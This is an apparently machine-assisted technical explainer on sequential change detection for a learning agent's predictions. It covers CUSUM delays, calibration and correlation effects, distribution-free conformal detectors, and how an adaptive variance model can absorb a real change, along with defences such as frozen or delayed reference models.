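The alarm goes off on the sixth reading after the change. The largest z was 2.1, so the ±3 rule would not have triggered on any of these readings, although its false-alarm rate is about the same (one in 370 steps, compared with roughly one in 340 for this CUSUM).

Without the reset, the sum would have reached only 2.8, because it would still include the −2.0 from the first four steps. After a million quiet steps, the sum would be hugely negative, and the alarm would come far too late. The last step on which W was zero is also an estimate of when the change happened. Here it is exactly right, but noise often moves it by a few steps.

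This sum detects only upward shifts. The agent can detect downward shifts as well by running a second sum on −z, which roughly doubles the false-alarm rate.

### How long detection takes

In 1971, Lorden asked which detector, among all those with a false-alarm rate of at most α, has the shortest average delay in the worst case over all change times and earlier readings. He proved that no detector can do substantially better than CUSUM when false alarms are very rare, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a tribute to his work, recounts. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM solves Lorden's problem exactly, a result that *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) restates. In 1998, Lai extended the lower limit on delay to a less pessimistic measure that averages over the earlier readings. According to the review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022),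 his result also covers dependent data, provided that the average log-likelihood ratio converges to a constant.

These proofs assume that the designer knows both f₀ and f₁. With a threshold of ln(1/α), the delay is then approximately:

delay ≈ ln(1/α) / D

Here D is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one, ∫ f₁ ln(f₁/f₀), which is the average of ℓ after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula as the evidence needed divided by the evidence per observation. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) applies it to a learning agent's predictions.

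For a Gaussian whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. At one false alarm in 10,000 steps, the evidence needed is ln 10,000, or 9.21:

| Source and shift | δ | D | Delay by the formula | Delay with a tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, 0.5 | 5 | 12.5 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Clock, 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 15 |
| Television, 5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 49 |
| Television, 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.00125 | 7,400 | 1,500 |

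The last column differs because a threshold of 9.21 is higher than necessary. Siegmund's more detailed approximation gives about one false alarm in 140,000 steps at that threshold for the television's shift of 5. Lowering the threshold to about 6.6 raises the false alarm rate to the permitted one in 10,000 steps and shortens the delay to 49 steps.

Either way, the television's shift of 5 takes dozens of steps to detect, while the clock's shift of 0.5 takes about one, even though it is a tenth of the size. Dividing by the predicted deviation does not make a change that is small relative to the noise easier to detect. Doubling the noise divides D by four, which quadruples the delay given by the formula. Since CUSUM is optimal for a known shift, accumulating the same readings differently would not help. To detect the shift sooner, the agent would need a less noisy sensor or a model that predicts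 part of the noise.

An agent seldom knows δ in advance. Dividing the sum above by δ gives a sum of z − k, where the constant k is called the allowance. The usual advice is that k works best at half the shift the designer most wants to detect (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*, lecture slides). A common default is k = 0.5, which targets a shift of one standard deviation.

A wrong guess delays the alarm less than one might expect. With the default allowance, the television's shift of 5 makes z − k average zero, so the sum stops drifting down but does not drift up. By Siegmund's approximation, chance fluctuations then carry it over the threshold after about 73 steps on average, compared with 49 for the best allowance.

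### When the predicted variance is slightly wrong

If the agent doesn't know what the new rule will look like, it could add up the excess NLL, ½(z² − 1), which rises after any shift in the mean or increase in the noise. But this score averages exactly zero before a change, so the sum has no downward drift. Even with a perfect model, a sum that resets at zero would reach 9.21 roughly every 200 steps.

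A small calibration error makes false alarms come much sooner. If the predicted deviation is 10% too small, the average z² is 1/0.9², or 1.23, and the sum of excess NLL climbs by about 0.12 a step on average even when nothing has changed. This drift alone takes the sum to the threshold of 9.21 in about 80 steps, and raising the threshold to 100 only delays the alarm to about step 850. With negative drift, the time to a false alarm instead grows exponentially with the threshold.

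For comparison, the television's shift of 5 raises the average excess NLL by 0.125. A detector that adds up this score therefore cannot distinguish a real shift of half a standard deviation from a 10% error in the predicted standard deviation. Such an error would hardly affect a z of 3 on one step, but accumulation amplifies a persistent error just as it does a persistent change.

Adding up the signed z is more robust to this fault, because positive and negative errors still cancel. For the CUSUM tuned to the television's shift of 5, a deviation 10% too small makes false alarms only about five times as frequent. But the signed sum is sensitive to errors in the mean. If the model's predictions were too low by a quarter of a deviation, ℓ would average zero instead of −0.125, and the sum would lose the downward drift that limits false alarms.

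*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) reports a similar problem with sequences of successes and failures. A CUSUM designed with both success probabilities 0.1 too high performed substantially worse, for every pair tested, than a method that does not require those probabilities. In one case, the CUSUM was designed for a change from 0.4 to 0.7 when the real change was from 0.3 to 0.6.

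### Choosing the allowance and the threshold

Subtracting an allowance c from the excess NLL at each step corrects the upward drift. Cooper and Meyn (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, analyse CUSUM with scores that are not log-likelihood ratios. The score must average less than zero before the change and more than zero after it. When changes are rare, the threshold h depends on the positive number θ for which e^(θ × score) averages 1 before the change. The time to a false alarm grows roughly as e^(θh), so h should be about ln(1/α)/θ. For a true log-likelihood ratio, θ is 1, which gives the earlier threshold of ln(1/α).

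For the excess NLL with an allowance of c, θ solves −ln(1 − θ) = θ(1 + 2c). These are the resulting thresholds and delays at about one false alarm in 10,000 steps, if the model is calibrated:

| Allowance c | Threshold | Delay, δ = 0.5 | Delay, δ = 1 | Delay, δ = 2 | Delay, δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52 | 700 | 116 | 27 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 18 | no upward drift | 60 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 12 | no upward drift | no upward drift | 8 | 1 |

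A larger allowance permits a lower threshold, which speeds up the detection of large changes. But smaller changes then stop producing an upward drift, and the sum reaches the threshold only by chance. The table also shows how much longer detection takes when the direction of the shift is unknown. For δ = 0.5, the shortest delay with the excess NLL is about 690 steps, compared with 74 by the same kind of formula for the signed sum. To detect both small and large changes, an agent can run signed sums for small shifts alongside an excess NLL sum with a large allowance.

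The allowance has to exceed the drift that miscalibration causes. An allowance of 0.05 would be too small if the predicted standard deviation were 10% too low, because that error adds 0.12 a step. An allowance of 0.2 would keep the drift negative, at −0.08, but false alarms would still occur at tens of times the rate in the table. The threshold should therefore come from data rather than the formula.

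To set the threshold, the designer needs long runs in which the environment did not change, separate from the data used to fit the mean and the variance. The designer runs the detector over them with the chosen allowance, restarts it after each alarm, and raises the threshold until the average time between alarms is long enough. The standard deviation of the times between false alarms is about equal to their average, so estimating an average of 10,000 steps to within 10% takes about 100 alarms, or a million steps. With less data, the designer can measure the average at several lower thresholds and extrapolate, since its logarithm should rise roughly linearly with the threshold.

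The runs should also visit the places where the agent will work, in similar proportions. If the model is overconfident about one room, a threshold set elsewhere will fail there. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) warns that finding a tight threshold, or even a valid one, can be hard without a known distribution or a good sample of stationary data.

### Correlated errors

All the delays and thresholds above are based on the assumption that errors are independent from one step to the next, but an agent's errors are often correlated. If the model's estimate of a floor's friction is slightly wrong, the model will make similar errors for as long as the agent stays on that floor.

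Suppose that each standardized error equals half the previous one plus fresh noise, scaled so that z still has a variance of 1. The calibration check on average z² would still pass. But the variance of a long sum of errors would be three times as large, because errors tend to have the same sign as the ones just before them. For the television's detector with a threshold of 9.21, the average time to a false alarm would fall from about 140,000 steps to a few hundred.

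Raising the threshold restores the false-alarm rate but lengthens the delay. A better model would predict each error from the previous one and score only the remainder. This removes the false alarms, but after the first step it also removes half of any lasting shift, because the model predicts that half from the previous error. Even though the remaining noise is smaller, each reading provides only a third as much evidence as an independent one, so the formula's delay for the television's shift of 5 rises from 74 steps to about 220. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) also found, in simulations of this kind of process, that CUSUM had difficulty with shifts when successive observations were positively correlated.

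The agent can measure the correlation between successive values of z on held-out runs. Setting the threshold on whole runs, in their original order, accounts for whatever correlation remains. Shuffling the steps first would remove this correlation and make the threshold too low.

### Detectors that need no exact density

CUSUM requires knowing the density of the score both before and after the change. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) calls this a very strong assumption, and two families of methods weaken it.

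The e-detectors of Shin and colleagues replace the likelihood ratio with any non-negative quantity L whose average, given everything observed so far, is at most 1 while nothing has changed. Their version of CUSUM updates a value M as follows:

M = L × max(previous M, 1)

If L is the likelihood ratio, taking logarithms turns this into ordinary CUSUM. A second version, M = L × (previous M + 1), adds up the evidence for every possible starting time instead of keeping only the largest. Both raise an alarm when M reaches 1/α, which guarantees an average of at least 1/α steps to a false alarm. This holds because, in a stationary environment, the expected value of M at the alarm is at most the expected time of the alarm. M is at least 1/α at the alarm, so the expected time is too. At the same threshold, the second version always detects a change at least as early as the first, so the paper recommends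 it.

They demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' point margins over several basketball seasons. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and looked for a rise in the average margin from below −1 to above 1. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team. This is a single series with a well-known answer, so it is more an illustration than a test of the method.

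A natural choice for an agent is L = e^(δz − δ²/2). Its average is at most 1 for any noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with the predicted deviation. But if the predicted deviation is 10% too small, the average can exceed 1 and the guarantee fails. The designer can enlarge the deviation by 11% to cover this error, but that makes the delay about 23% longer if the original prediction was right. The guarantee also fails if the model could have predicted its errors from earlier ones, because the average of L must be at most 1 given the past.

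Conformal methods use ranks instead of densities. The agent computes a score, such as |z|, for each new reading. The share of earlier scores at least as large is the reading's conformal p-value. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the p-values (with random tie-breaking) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores.

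A conformal test martingale turns these p-values into a bet against exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an example in which a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it at each step by:

(1 − λp) / (1 − λ/2)

This factor averages 1 when p is uniform, so the gambler cannot expect to gain while nothing changes. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With λ = 0.9, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.74, and six in a row take it past 20, the threshold that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%. No single reading can double the wealth. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) therefore recommends these martingales for deciding whether a whole stream still follows its old regime, and ordinary conformal p-values for finding individual outliers.

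Rank-based tests still need scaled errors. If an agent that had mostly watched the clock turned to the television, its raw errors would no longer be exchangeable and the wealth would grow rapidly, although neither source had changed. Standardizing the errors would largely prevent this. *WATCH* (2025) addresses the same problem for deployed classifiers. It weights the earlier data to adapt to mild shifts in the inputs, and reserves the alarm for harmful shifts, such as a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Standard martingales can also miss harmful shifts. In simulations for *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), they detected a shift that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10% in only a small fraction of 50 runs, even when the shift came after a period of normal operation.

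A test that keeps adding new scores to its comparison set can miss a change, because scores from after the change join the set and make later ones look ordinary. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, compare every reading with a fixed reference set instead. Without a correction, reusing the same set produces too many false alarms, because any sampling error in it biases every later comparison in the same direction. They therefore deduct an allowance from each bet for the possible error in the reference distribution, which is at most √(ln(2/δ′)/(2n)) with probability 1 − δ′ for n reference scores.

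With 2,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, this error is about 0.03. The television's shift of 5 raises the average rank of the signed z from 0.5 to 0.64, an increase that easily exceeds the charge. A shift of 0.5 raises it only to 0.514, so the bets would lose money however long the agent waited. Detecting that shift would take more than about 9,300 reference scores.

Kuang and Xia avoid this penalty in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) by working out the exact probability of each rank given the previous ones. Their method detected shifts earlier than Shaer and colleagues' method in all the synthetic settings from the Shaer paper. They point out that a bet on whether ranks are high or low misses a pure change in noise. If the television's deviation doubled, signed errors would rank high as often as low. A second bet, on whether ranks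 are near the middle or the ends, detects this change, and averaging the two wealths preserves the guarantee. But they prove that with a fixed number of reference scores, no method that works for every distribution can detect every change reliably. In their method, the average signal per reading halves once the agent has seen about as many new scores as the reference set contains.

Late changes can also take longer to detect, because a gambler who keeps betting while nothing changes gradually loses wealth and has to win it back after the change. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the delay of a standard conformal martingale can therefore grow in proportion to the time before the change. To avoid this, the paper proposes starting a new bet at every step and combining all the bets. In simulations where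 the mean of a Gaussian shifted by 1.2 standard deviations, this method detected the changes that came latest up to about 350 times faster.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses the same idea with a fixed reference set. When the shift came after 4,000 ordinary readings, the median delay of Shaer and colleagues' method grew about ninefold, while that of Liu and colleagues' method barely changed. Liu and colleagues' method detected shifts two to five times faster than the earlier conformal methods after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary readings.

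Detection delay must grow with the time before the change if the agent requires a small probability of ever raising a false alarm. Liu and colleagues prove that the evidence needed then rises with the logarithm of that time. After 4,000 steps, this adds about 8.3 to the roughly 9.21 that a detector might otherwise need. Limiting the false-alarm rate instead avoids this increase, and it suits an agent that can check a false alarm and carry on. But a detector that often raises a false alarm at once and otherwise runs for a very long time can still have a long average time to a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore also limit the chance of a false alarm within the first m steps to m divided by the guaranteed average time.

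For independent readings, their version for a limited false-alarm rate learns a score that approximates the likelihood ratio, without knowing either density. Its delay matches that of CUSUM, ln(1/α)/D, but only in the limit of late changes, when there is plenty of earlier data. They also prove that any score that discards information about the likelihood ratio lengthens the delay. Ranks can protect an agent from false alarms when its predicted distribution has the wrong shape, but the speed of detection still depends on how well the score separates the old rule from the new one.

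## How a learned noise model can hide a real change

Every detector so far compares new errors with a noise level that the model learned under the old rule. This stops working if the predicted variance grows in response to the change. The errors stay large, but z shrinks back to its usual size and the detector raises no alarm. This is absorption, in which the model treats a real change as more noise. It can happen even to a well-trained model whose predicted variance was exactly right until the rule changed.

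A learned noise model can hide a real change if its variance output keeps training after the change, or if its training data come from both the old and new rules. Even a frozen model can hide a change that produces inputs absent from its training data.

### A variance output that keeps learning

Suppose that the clock jumps ahead by 0.3, or three predicted deviations, and the model's mean stays where it was. In units of the old variance, the average squared error rises from 1 to 1 + 3² = 10. After each reading, the model moves its predicted variance 5% of the way towards the latest squared error. On average, the variance after n updates is:

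v = 10 − 9 × 0.95ⁿ

| Updates since the jump | Predicted variance | Average squared error / predicted variance | Chance that a reading exceeds ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 0.03% |
| 20 | 6.8 | 1.5 | below 0.0001% |

Before the jump, the ±3 alarm goes off on 0.27% of steps. Ten updates after the jump, it goes off less often than that. If the first six or so readings after the jump don't trigger the alarm, it will probably never go off.

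A larger jump hardly lengthens this window, because after ten updates the ratio in the third column is at most 1/(1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 2.5, however far the clock moves. The size of the jump matters mainly for the first few readings, and the update rate determines how long the change stays visible.

Gradient descent has a similar effect. The derivative of the NLL with respect to ln σ² is −½(z² − 1), the negative of the excess NLL, so each training step raises the log variance in proportion to the excess NLL. This excess is also the score that an alarm adds up. In the running average above, each reading raises ln v by roughly 0.1 times its excess NLL. Because ln v must rise by only ln 10, or about 2.3, to match the new errors, the jump can produce a total excess of only about 23, however long it lasts.

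That limit matters for detectors that accumulate evidence. With an allowance of 0.5 per step and a threshold of 12, a detector with a frozen variance gains 4 per step on average and raises an alarm after about three readings. If the variance keeps updating, the average gains shrink until the sum peaks at about 12 a dozen readings after the jump, so random noise determines whether the detector raises an alarm. For a jump of two standard deviations, the sum peaks at only about 5, although a detector with a frozen variance would raise an alarm in about eight steps.

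A sum of signed errors works better. As the variance approaches 10, the average of z settles at 3/√10, or about 0.95, which still exceeds the usual allowance of 0.5. The sum therefore keeps growing, and in this example it passes its threshold after about four readings. But it can't detect an increase in the noise itself. If the clock's jitter doubled, the predicted variance would quadruple and z would have the same distribution as before.

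Absorption also slows relearning. The NLL divides the mean's gradient by the predicted variance, so once the variance has grown tenfold, an error of the same size pulls the mean towards the new time only a tenth as strongly.

### Training on data from both rules

Many agents train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which they draw examples at random. After a change, the buffer contains readings from both the old rule and the new one. If nothing in the input shows which rule produced a reading, the model has to fit both sets with a single mean and variance.

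Suppose a share p of the data comes from after a shift of Δ. The best single mean lies pΔ above the old mean and (1 − p)Δ below the new one. Averaging the squares of these gaps, weighted by the share of data on each side, gives:

pooled variance = noise + p(1 − p)Δ²

The distance from the pooled mean to the new mean, in pooled standard deviations, is (1 − p)Δ divided by the square root of this variance. As Δ grows, this distance approaches √((1 − p)/p) but never exceeds it.

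When the two halves are equal in size, each half's mean can lie at most 1 pooled standard deviation from the pooled mean. If the clock jumps by 0.5, the pooled standard deviation is 0.27 and each half's mean lies 0.93 standard deviations away. If it jumps by 5, the pooled standard deviation is 2.5 and the distance is 0.999 standard deviations, so a change ten times as large is almost no easier to see.

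The limit is 9.9 standard deviations when 1% of the data is new and 3 when 10% is new. An agent with a buffer of 100,000 steps, taking ten steps a second, reaches 10% new data about 17 minutes after the change. If its model has fully adjusted to the buffer by then, no shift, however large, can push the average reading under the new rule past the ±3 threshold.

A designer can cause the same problem by collecting supposedly stationary data over a period that includes a change. The earlier check on the average of z² would pass, because the pooled variance matches the pooled errors. A histogram of the PIT would reveal the problem, because with the jump of 5, nearly every z is close to −1 or +1, and the values of u pile up near 0.16 and 0.84.

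### A frozen model that meets unfamiliar inputs

Freezing the model prevents it from learning the larger errors, but its predicted variance still depends on its input. Suppose someone knocks the agent's camera, tilting every later view of the clock. The model makes its first prediction after the knock from an upright view, with the usual small variance, and the error is enormous. Every later prediction starts from a tilted view, for which the model may predict a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1. If the clock then jumps by 0.5, z shifts by only 0.5. The detector may therefore get one large score from the knock and no large scores afterwards.

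Whether the predicted variance grows depends on how the network extrapolates. Many networks use piecewise linear units and an exponential that keeps the variance positive. Along a straight line away from the training data, the log variance of such a network eventually changes at a constant rate, so the variance grows exponentially, shrinks exponentially or stays level. There are no training examples in that region to determine which.

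For this kind of reason, Detlefsen and colleagues forced the variance far from the data towards a preset value, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues warned that their variance estimates become less reliable there. Neither result shows how often networks become too cautious or stay overconfident. This would depend on the architecture, the random seed and the kind of unfamiliar input, so a designer has to measure it. One way is to tilt some recorded frames, or withhold a room from training, and compare the predicted variance with the squared errors on those inputs.

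An ensemble is more likely to widen the predicted variance. If each of five networks were independently as likely to widen its variance as to narrow it, all five would narrow it in only 1 of 32 cases, and one very large variance can dominate the average. Disagreement between the networks' means widens the total further. This extra variance was meant to prevent false alarms in unfamiliar rooms, but it also appears when a real change makes a familiar room look unfamiliar.

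A network that stayed overconfident about tilted views would instead keep producing large scores after the knock, correctly signaling a change. But it would be just as likely to produce them in a new room where nothing had changed. To tell the two cases apart, the detector needs other evidence of where the agent is, such as a record of its movements.

### Why a larger shift can be harder to detect

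Statisticians found a form of absorption in tests for a shift in the mean of a series. A test's power is its chance of detecting a change of a given size. *Sources of nonmonotonic power when testing for a shift in mean* (Vogelsang, 1998) showed that the power of some tests first rises with the size of the shift, as expected, but then falls, and can drop to zero if the shift is large enough. This pattern is called non-monotonic power.

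*A nonparametric adjustment for tests of changing mean* (Juhl, 2004) explains why these tests can miss a real shift. They have to allow for correlation between successive errors, and they estimate it from the same data in which they look for a shift. A lasting shift keeps the errors on one side of the overall mean for a long time, then on the other. This looks like strong correlation, so the test treats the shift as part of a slowly wandering series with a large variance.

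A worked example shows how strong the effect can be. Take 200 independent readings with a variance of 1 and a shift of δ halfway through. The test statistic is the reduction in the sum of squared errors from allowing a separate mean in each half, divided by the long-run variance. The long-run variance is the variance of a long sum of errors, divided by the number of errors. If each error equals ρ times the previous one plus fresh noise, it is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the ordinary variance. Here its true value is 1, but an analyst who assumes a constant mean gets these approximate estimates:

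| Shift δ | Apparent ρ | Apparent long-run variance | Statistic with the true variance | Statistic with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.9 | 50 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 5.9 | 200 | 34 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 17 | 450 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 89 | 1,250 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 957 | 5,000 | 5 |

At 8.85, a common 5% threshold for tests of this kind, the test detects the shift of one deviation but misses the shift of ten.

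Perron and Yamamoto (2012), in *On the Usefulness or Lack Thereof of Optimality Criteria for Structural Change*, found this problem in the US real interest rate. Between 1961 and 1986, the rate had three apparent breaks, the largest a jump of 7.44 percentage points in 1980. A test that Elliott and Müller proposed in 2006 as nearly optimal estimates the variance as if the mean were constant. It did not detect a break, even at the 10% level. The sup-Wald test, which tries every possible break date and estimates the variance after allowing for a break, gave a statistic of 74.5, far above the threshold of 8.85.

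The same two tests gave a similar result for euro area inflation. Elliott and Müller's test missed a large change in the average rate that the sup-Wald test found easily. In one version of the model, both tests detected a modest change in how inflation responds to economic output. In simulations, Elliott and Müller's test was slightly better at detecting very small changes, for which it is provably nearly optimal.

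Perron and Yamamoto also tested correcting for correlation only when a preliminary check finds it, and the test's power still collapsed when the shift was large. Such a shift makes independent errors look correlated, so the check triggers the correction.

### Estimating the noise without the shift

The sup-Wald test addresses this problem by estimating the variance after allowing for a possible shift. But when the errors are correlated, the test can fit a shift to random wandering in the series, remove it, and so underestimate the noise variance.

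A long-run variance estimate adds the ordinary variance of the errors to their covariances at a range of time lags. Kejriwal (2009), in *Tests for a mean shift with good size and monotonic power*, proposed a compromise that allows for a shift when computing the variance and choosing the range of lags, but not when computing the covariances. He identified the choice of range as the main cause of non-monotonic power. With the standard automatic rule, a larger shift increases both the covariances and the number of them in the sum, so the test statistic's denominator grows faster than its numerator.

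His simulations compared how often each version finds a shift when there is none. The intended rate was 5%, and these figures are for the sup version of each test on 120 observations:

| Correlation between successive errors | Variance ignores the shift | Variance allows for the shift | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 14.0% | 5.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 20.3% | 4.5% |
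| 0.9 | 0.4% | 44.0% | 2.0% |

The hybrid's power rose with the size of the shift, apart from a slight dip when the errors were independent. When the errors were strongly correlated, its sup version was less powerful than versions that average over possible dates. Kejriwal's theory predicts that the statistic levels off for large shifts instead of falling.

Juhl instead subtracts a local average from the series before estimating the correlation. The local average follows the changing mean, so the remaining errors contain little of the shift. In simulations where the mean of a 200-step series rose and later returned, the power of the original tests rose and then fell as the shift grew, while the adjusted tests had excellent power for all the larger shifts. The adjusted tests had false-alarm rates between 2.2% and 5.8%, against an intended 5%. In *Tests for changing mean with monotonic power*,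 Juhl and Xiao (2009) show theoretically that the adjustment does not change the tests' behaviour on stable data in large samples.

An agent can use this idea by training its variance output on the differences between successive errors. If the errors are independent, half the average squared difference equals the noise variance. In the 200-step example, a shift of ten standard deviations raises this estimate from 1 to about 1.25, while the ordinary variance rises to 26. But if successive errors have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is only half the true variance, and false alarms increase. This method also doesn't prevent absorption when the noise itself changes.

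### Keeping a reference model

The most direct defence is for the agent to keep a fixed copy of its model, called a reference model, and use it to judge new data by the old rule. Another copy keeps learning and guides the agent's actions. Since the reference model's mean and variance don't adapt to the change, z stays large for as long as the new rule lasts.

Perron and Yamamoto (2018), in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, argue for separating forecasting from testing whether the forecasts have deteriorated. Refitting a model as data arrive usually gives better forecasts, but a fixed model is better for the test because it keeps the errors from before and after the change as different as possible.

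Their simulations used 150 observations with a noise deviation of 1 and a shift in the mean halfway through. The model predicted each value from the previous one, and the test looked for a change in the average squared error. The table shows how often it found one, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Shift | Model fitted once | Refitted on all data so far | Refitted on a recent window |
|---|---|---|---|
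| 0 | 8.8% | 6.6% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 88.0% | 18.8% | 12.3% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 79.3% | 48.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 42.7% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.2% | 0% |

A refitted model can hide a change through its predictions as well as through an inflated variance. It gives more and more weight to the previous value, until it predicts that each reading will be close to the last. A lasting shift then produces one large error when it happens and normal errors afterwards. An agent whose model takes recent observations as input could learn to predict the same way.

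The pattern also appeared in monthly oil prices from 1986 to 2011. With a model that used the previous month's price, the statistic was 176 when the model stayed fixed, but with either kind of refitting it was about 6.5 and not significant. Perron and Yamamoto point out that a graph of the series shows large changes in level, so any good test should clearly detect a change.

Freezing the reference model helps only if all its training data come from before the change. In another experiment, the model was trained once on the first 100 observations, the last 25 of which came after the shift. The test's power peaked at about 21% and fell to 0.5% for the largest shift. The variance estimate used to scale the errors can also hide a change. When the mean moved away and came back, a test whose variance estimate allowed for only one change detected the largest shift 5% of the time, even with a fixed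 model. A test that allowed for up to five changes always detected it.

The main drawback of a reference model is that it also raises alarms for harmless drift. Suppose the clock gains 0.0001 per step as it warms up, which is a thousandth of a predicted deviation and doesn't affect the agent's task. A signed sum with an allowance of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would typically raise an alarm within about 500 steps, when the clock had moved by less than half its ordinary jitter. Alarms would then become increasingly frequent until someone replaced the reference.

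A reference model also has no data from places the agent first visited after the freeze. It needs the allowance for ignorance described earlier in those places, which makes it less sensitive there.

### Delaying the updates

The agent can use a copy of its model from L steps ago as the reference instead of freezing the reference permanently. A steady drift then produces a constant error instead of a growing one. With L = 100, the warming clock is always 0.1 deviations ahead of the reference, which raises the false-alarm rate from one in 10,000 steps to about one in 2,800. With L = 1,000, it is a full deviation ahead, and the alarm goes off about every 15 steps.

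A real change now stays fully visible for only L steps, after which the reference starts to include what the model has learned from the new data. With L = 100, the detector has time to find the television's shift of 5, which takes about 49 steps to detect. It would almost certainly miss the shift of 0.5, which takes about 1,500. The delay has to be longer than detection takes but shorter than harmless drift takes to become noticeable, and for some changes no delay meets both conditions.

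When an alarm goes off, the agent should stop advancing the reference. CUSUM's estimate of when the change happened shows roughly which data to keep out of the old model.

### Capping the growth of the variance

A cap lets the model keep learning but limits how far its predicted variance can exceed the reference model's for the same input. The comparison must use the same input because the predicted variance should rise by a factor of 10,000 when an agent turns from the clock to the television.

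If the cap is twice the reference variance, the clock's jump of three deviations produces an average z² of at least 5 as long as the mean stays wrong. But the model can still fully absorb any shift of up to one deviation, since that no more than doubles the average squared error. In general, a cap of C times the reference variance lets the model absorb shifts of up to √(C − 1) deviations.

The warming clock doesn't cause a problem under this cap if the learning model's mean keeps up with it, but a harmless increase in noise does. If dust gradually builds up on the camera lens and doubles the standard deviation of the readings, the true variance is four times the reference, but the predicted variance stops at twice the reference. The average z² then stays at 2, and the ±3 alarm goes off on 3.4% of steps instead of 0.27%.

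Limiting how fast the predicted variance can grow avoids much of this. If the log variance can rise by at most 0.01 per step, the jump of three deviations takes at least 230 steps to absorb, which gives the detector time to respond. Dust that doubles the standard deviation over an hour, or 36,000 steps, needs a rise of only 0.00004 per step, well below the limit. A sensor that doubled its noise within 100 steps of being switched on would exceed the limit and cause false alarms. If the agent doesn't act on a real change in time, the variance still absorbs it eventually.

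### Raising an alarm on the predicted variance

A learned noise model can absorb a real change only by predicting a larger variance. The agent can therefore track the ratio of the current predicted variance to the reference model's for the same inputs, and raise an alarm when the ratio passes a threshold.

In the running-average example, ordinary noise makes the predicted variance fluctuate around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.23. After the jump of three deviations, the predicted variance passes 2 on the third update on average. Smaller shifts are harder to detect this way. A shift of one deviation raises the variance only to 2, and a shift of half a deviation raises it to 1.25, which is within the ordinary fluctuation.

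The warming clock doesn't set off the alarm. If the mean moves 5% of the way towards each new reading, it lags the clock by 0.02 deviations, which adds only 0.0004 to the variance. The dust would set off the alarm once the variance had doubled, however slowly that happened. A jump in the clock and an increase in its noise both raise the variance, so this alarm can't be used to distinguish them.

The learning model's failure to flag drift is a benefit only while the drift is harmless. After 10,000 steps the warming clock would be ten deviations from its original time, and neither z nor the learning model's predicted variance would show it. An agent that needs the correct time should also keep the original reference model and compare the two models' means in ordinary units. The task has to set the limit for that comparison, such as how many minutes late the agent can be, because predicted noise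 doesn't show which drifts do harm.

Of these defences, only a fixed reference from before the change keeps the change visible indefinitely. The others leave a limited time to respond, but they tolerate more of the drift an agent will meet in practice. A reasonable default seems to be using a delayed reference to detect sudden changes, and an original reference with a tolerance in real units to detect slow ones.

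### When frequent switching is noise

Treating switches as noise is sometimes correct. If a clock switches at random between two times on every step, the switching is part of its rule, and a wide or two-peaked prediction describes it properly. But if the clock switches once a year, treating the two times as noise would be a mistake.

Perron and Yamamoto (2012) formalize this boundary. In one of their models, the mean shifts by a random amount with a small probability at each step. If the expected number of shifts in the whole record stays fixed as the record gets longer, the shifts are rare events that a test can look for. If the probability per step stays fixed instead, Perron and Yamamoto regard the series as a random walk, whose wandering is its normal behavior.

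For a particular agent, the boundary depends on whether following the switches predicts better than averaging over them. Suppose the clock alternates between two times 0.5 apart and the television between two means 5 apart. Each spends half its time under either rule, and the agent remembers both rules, so it only has to detect which one is in force. The cost below is the average extra NLL compared with always knowing the current rule:

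| Source | Cost of one pooled Gaussian | Cost of using the wrong rule | Steps to detect a switch | Regime length at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0.99 per step | 12.5 per step | about 1 | about 13 steps |
| Television | 0.03 per step | 0.125 per step | about 49 | about 200 steps |

If both sources switched every 50 steps, the agent should track the clock's switches as real changes and treat the television's as noise. These lengths are rough because they ignore false alarms and assume a threshold that gives one false alarm in 10,000 steps. An agent that had to relearn the rule after every switch would need longer regimes to make the effort worthwhile.

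The boundary also depends on the model's inputs. Suppose a lamp beside the clock is lit whenever the clock shows the later time. A model that receives the lamp as input can predict every reading to within 0.1, so for that model the switching is neither noise nor a change of rule. If the lamp stopped matching the clock while the clock kept switching at the same rate, that would be a change, but a model without the lamp as input could never detect it.

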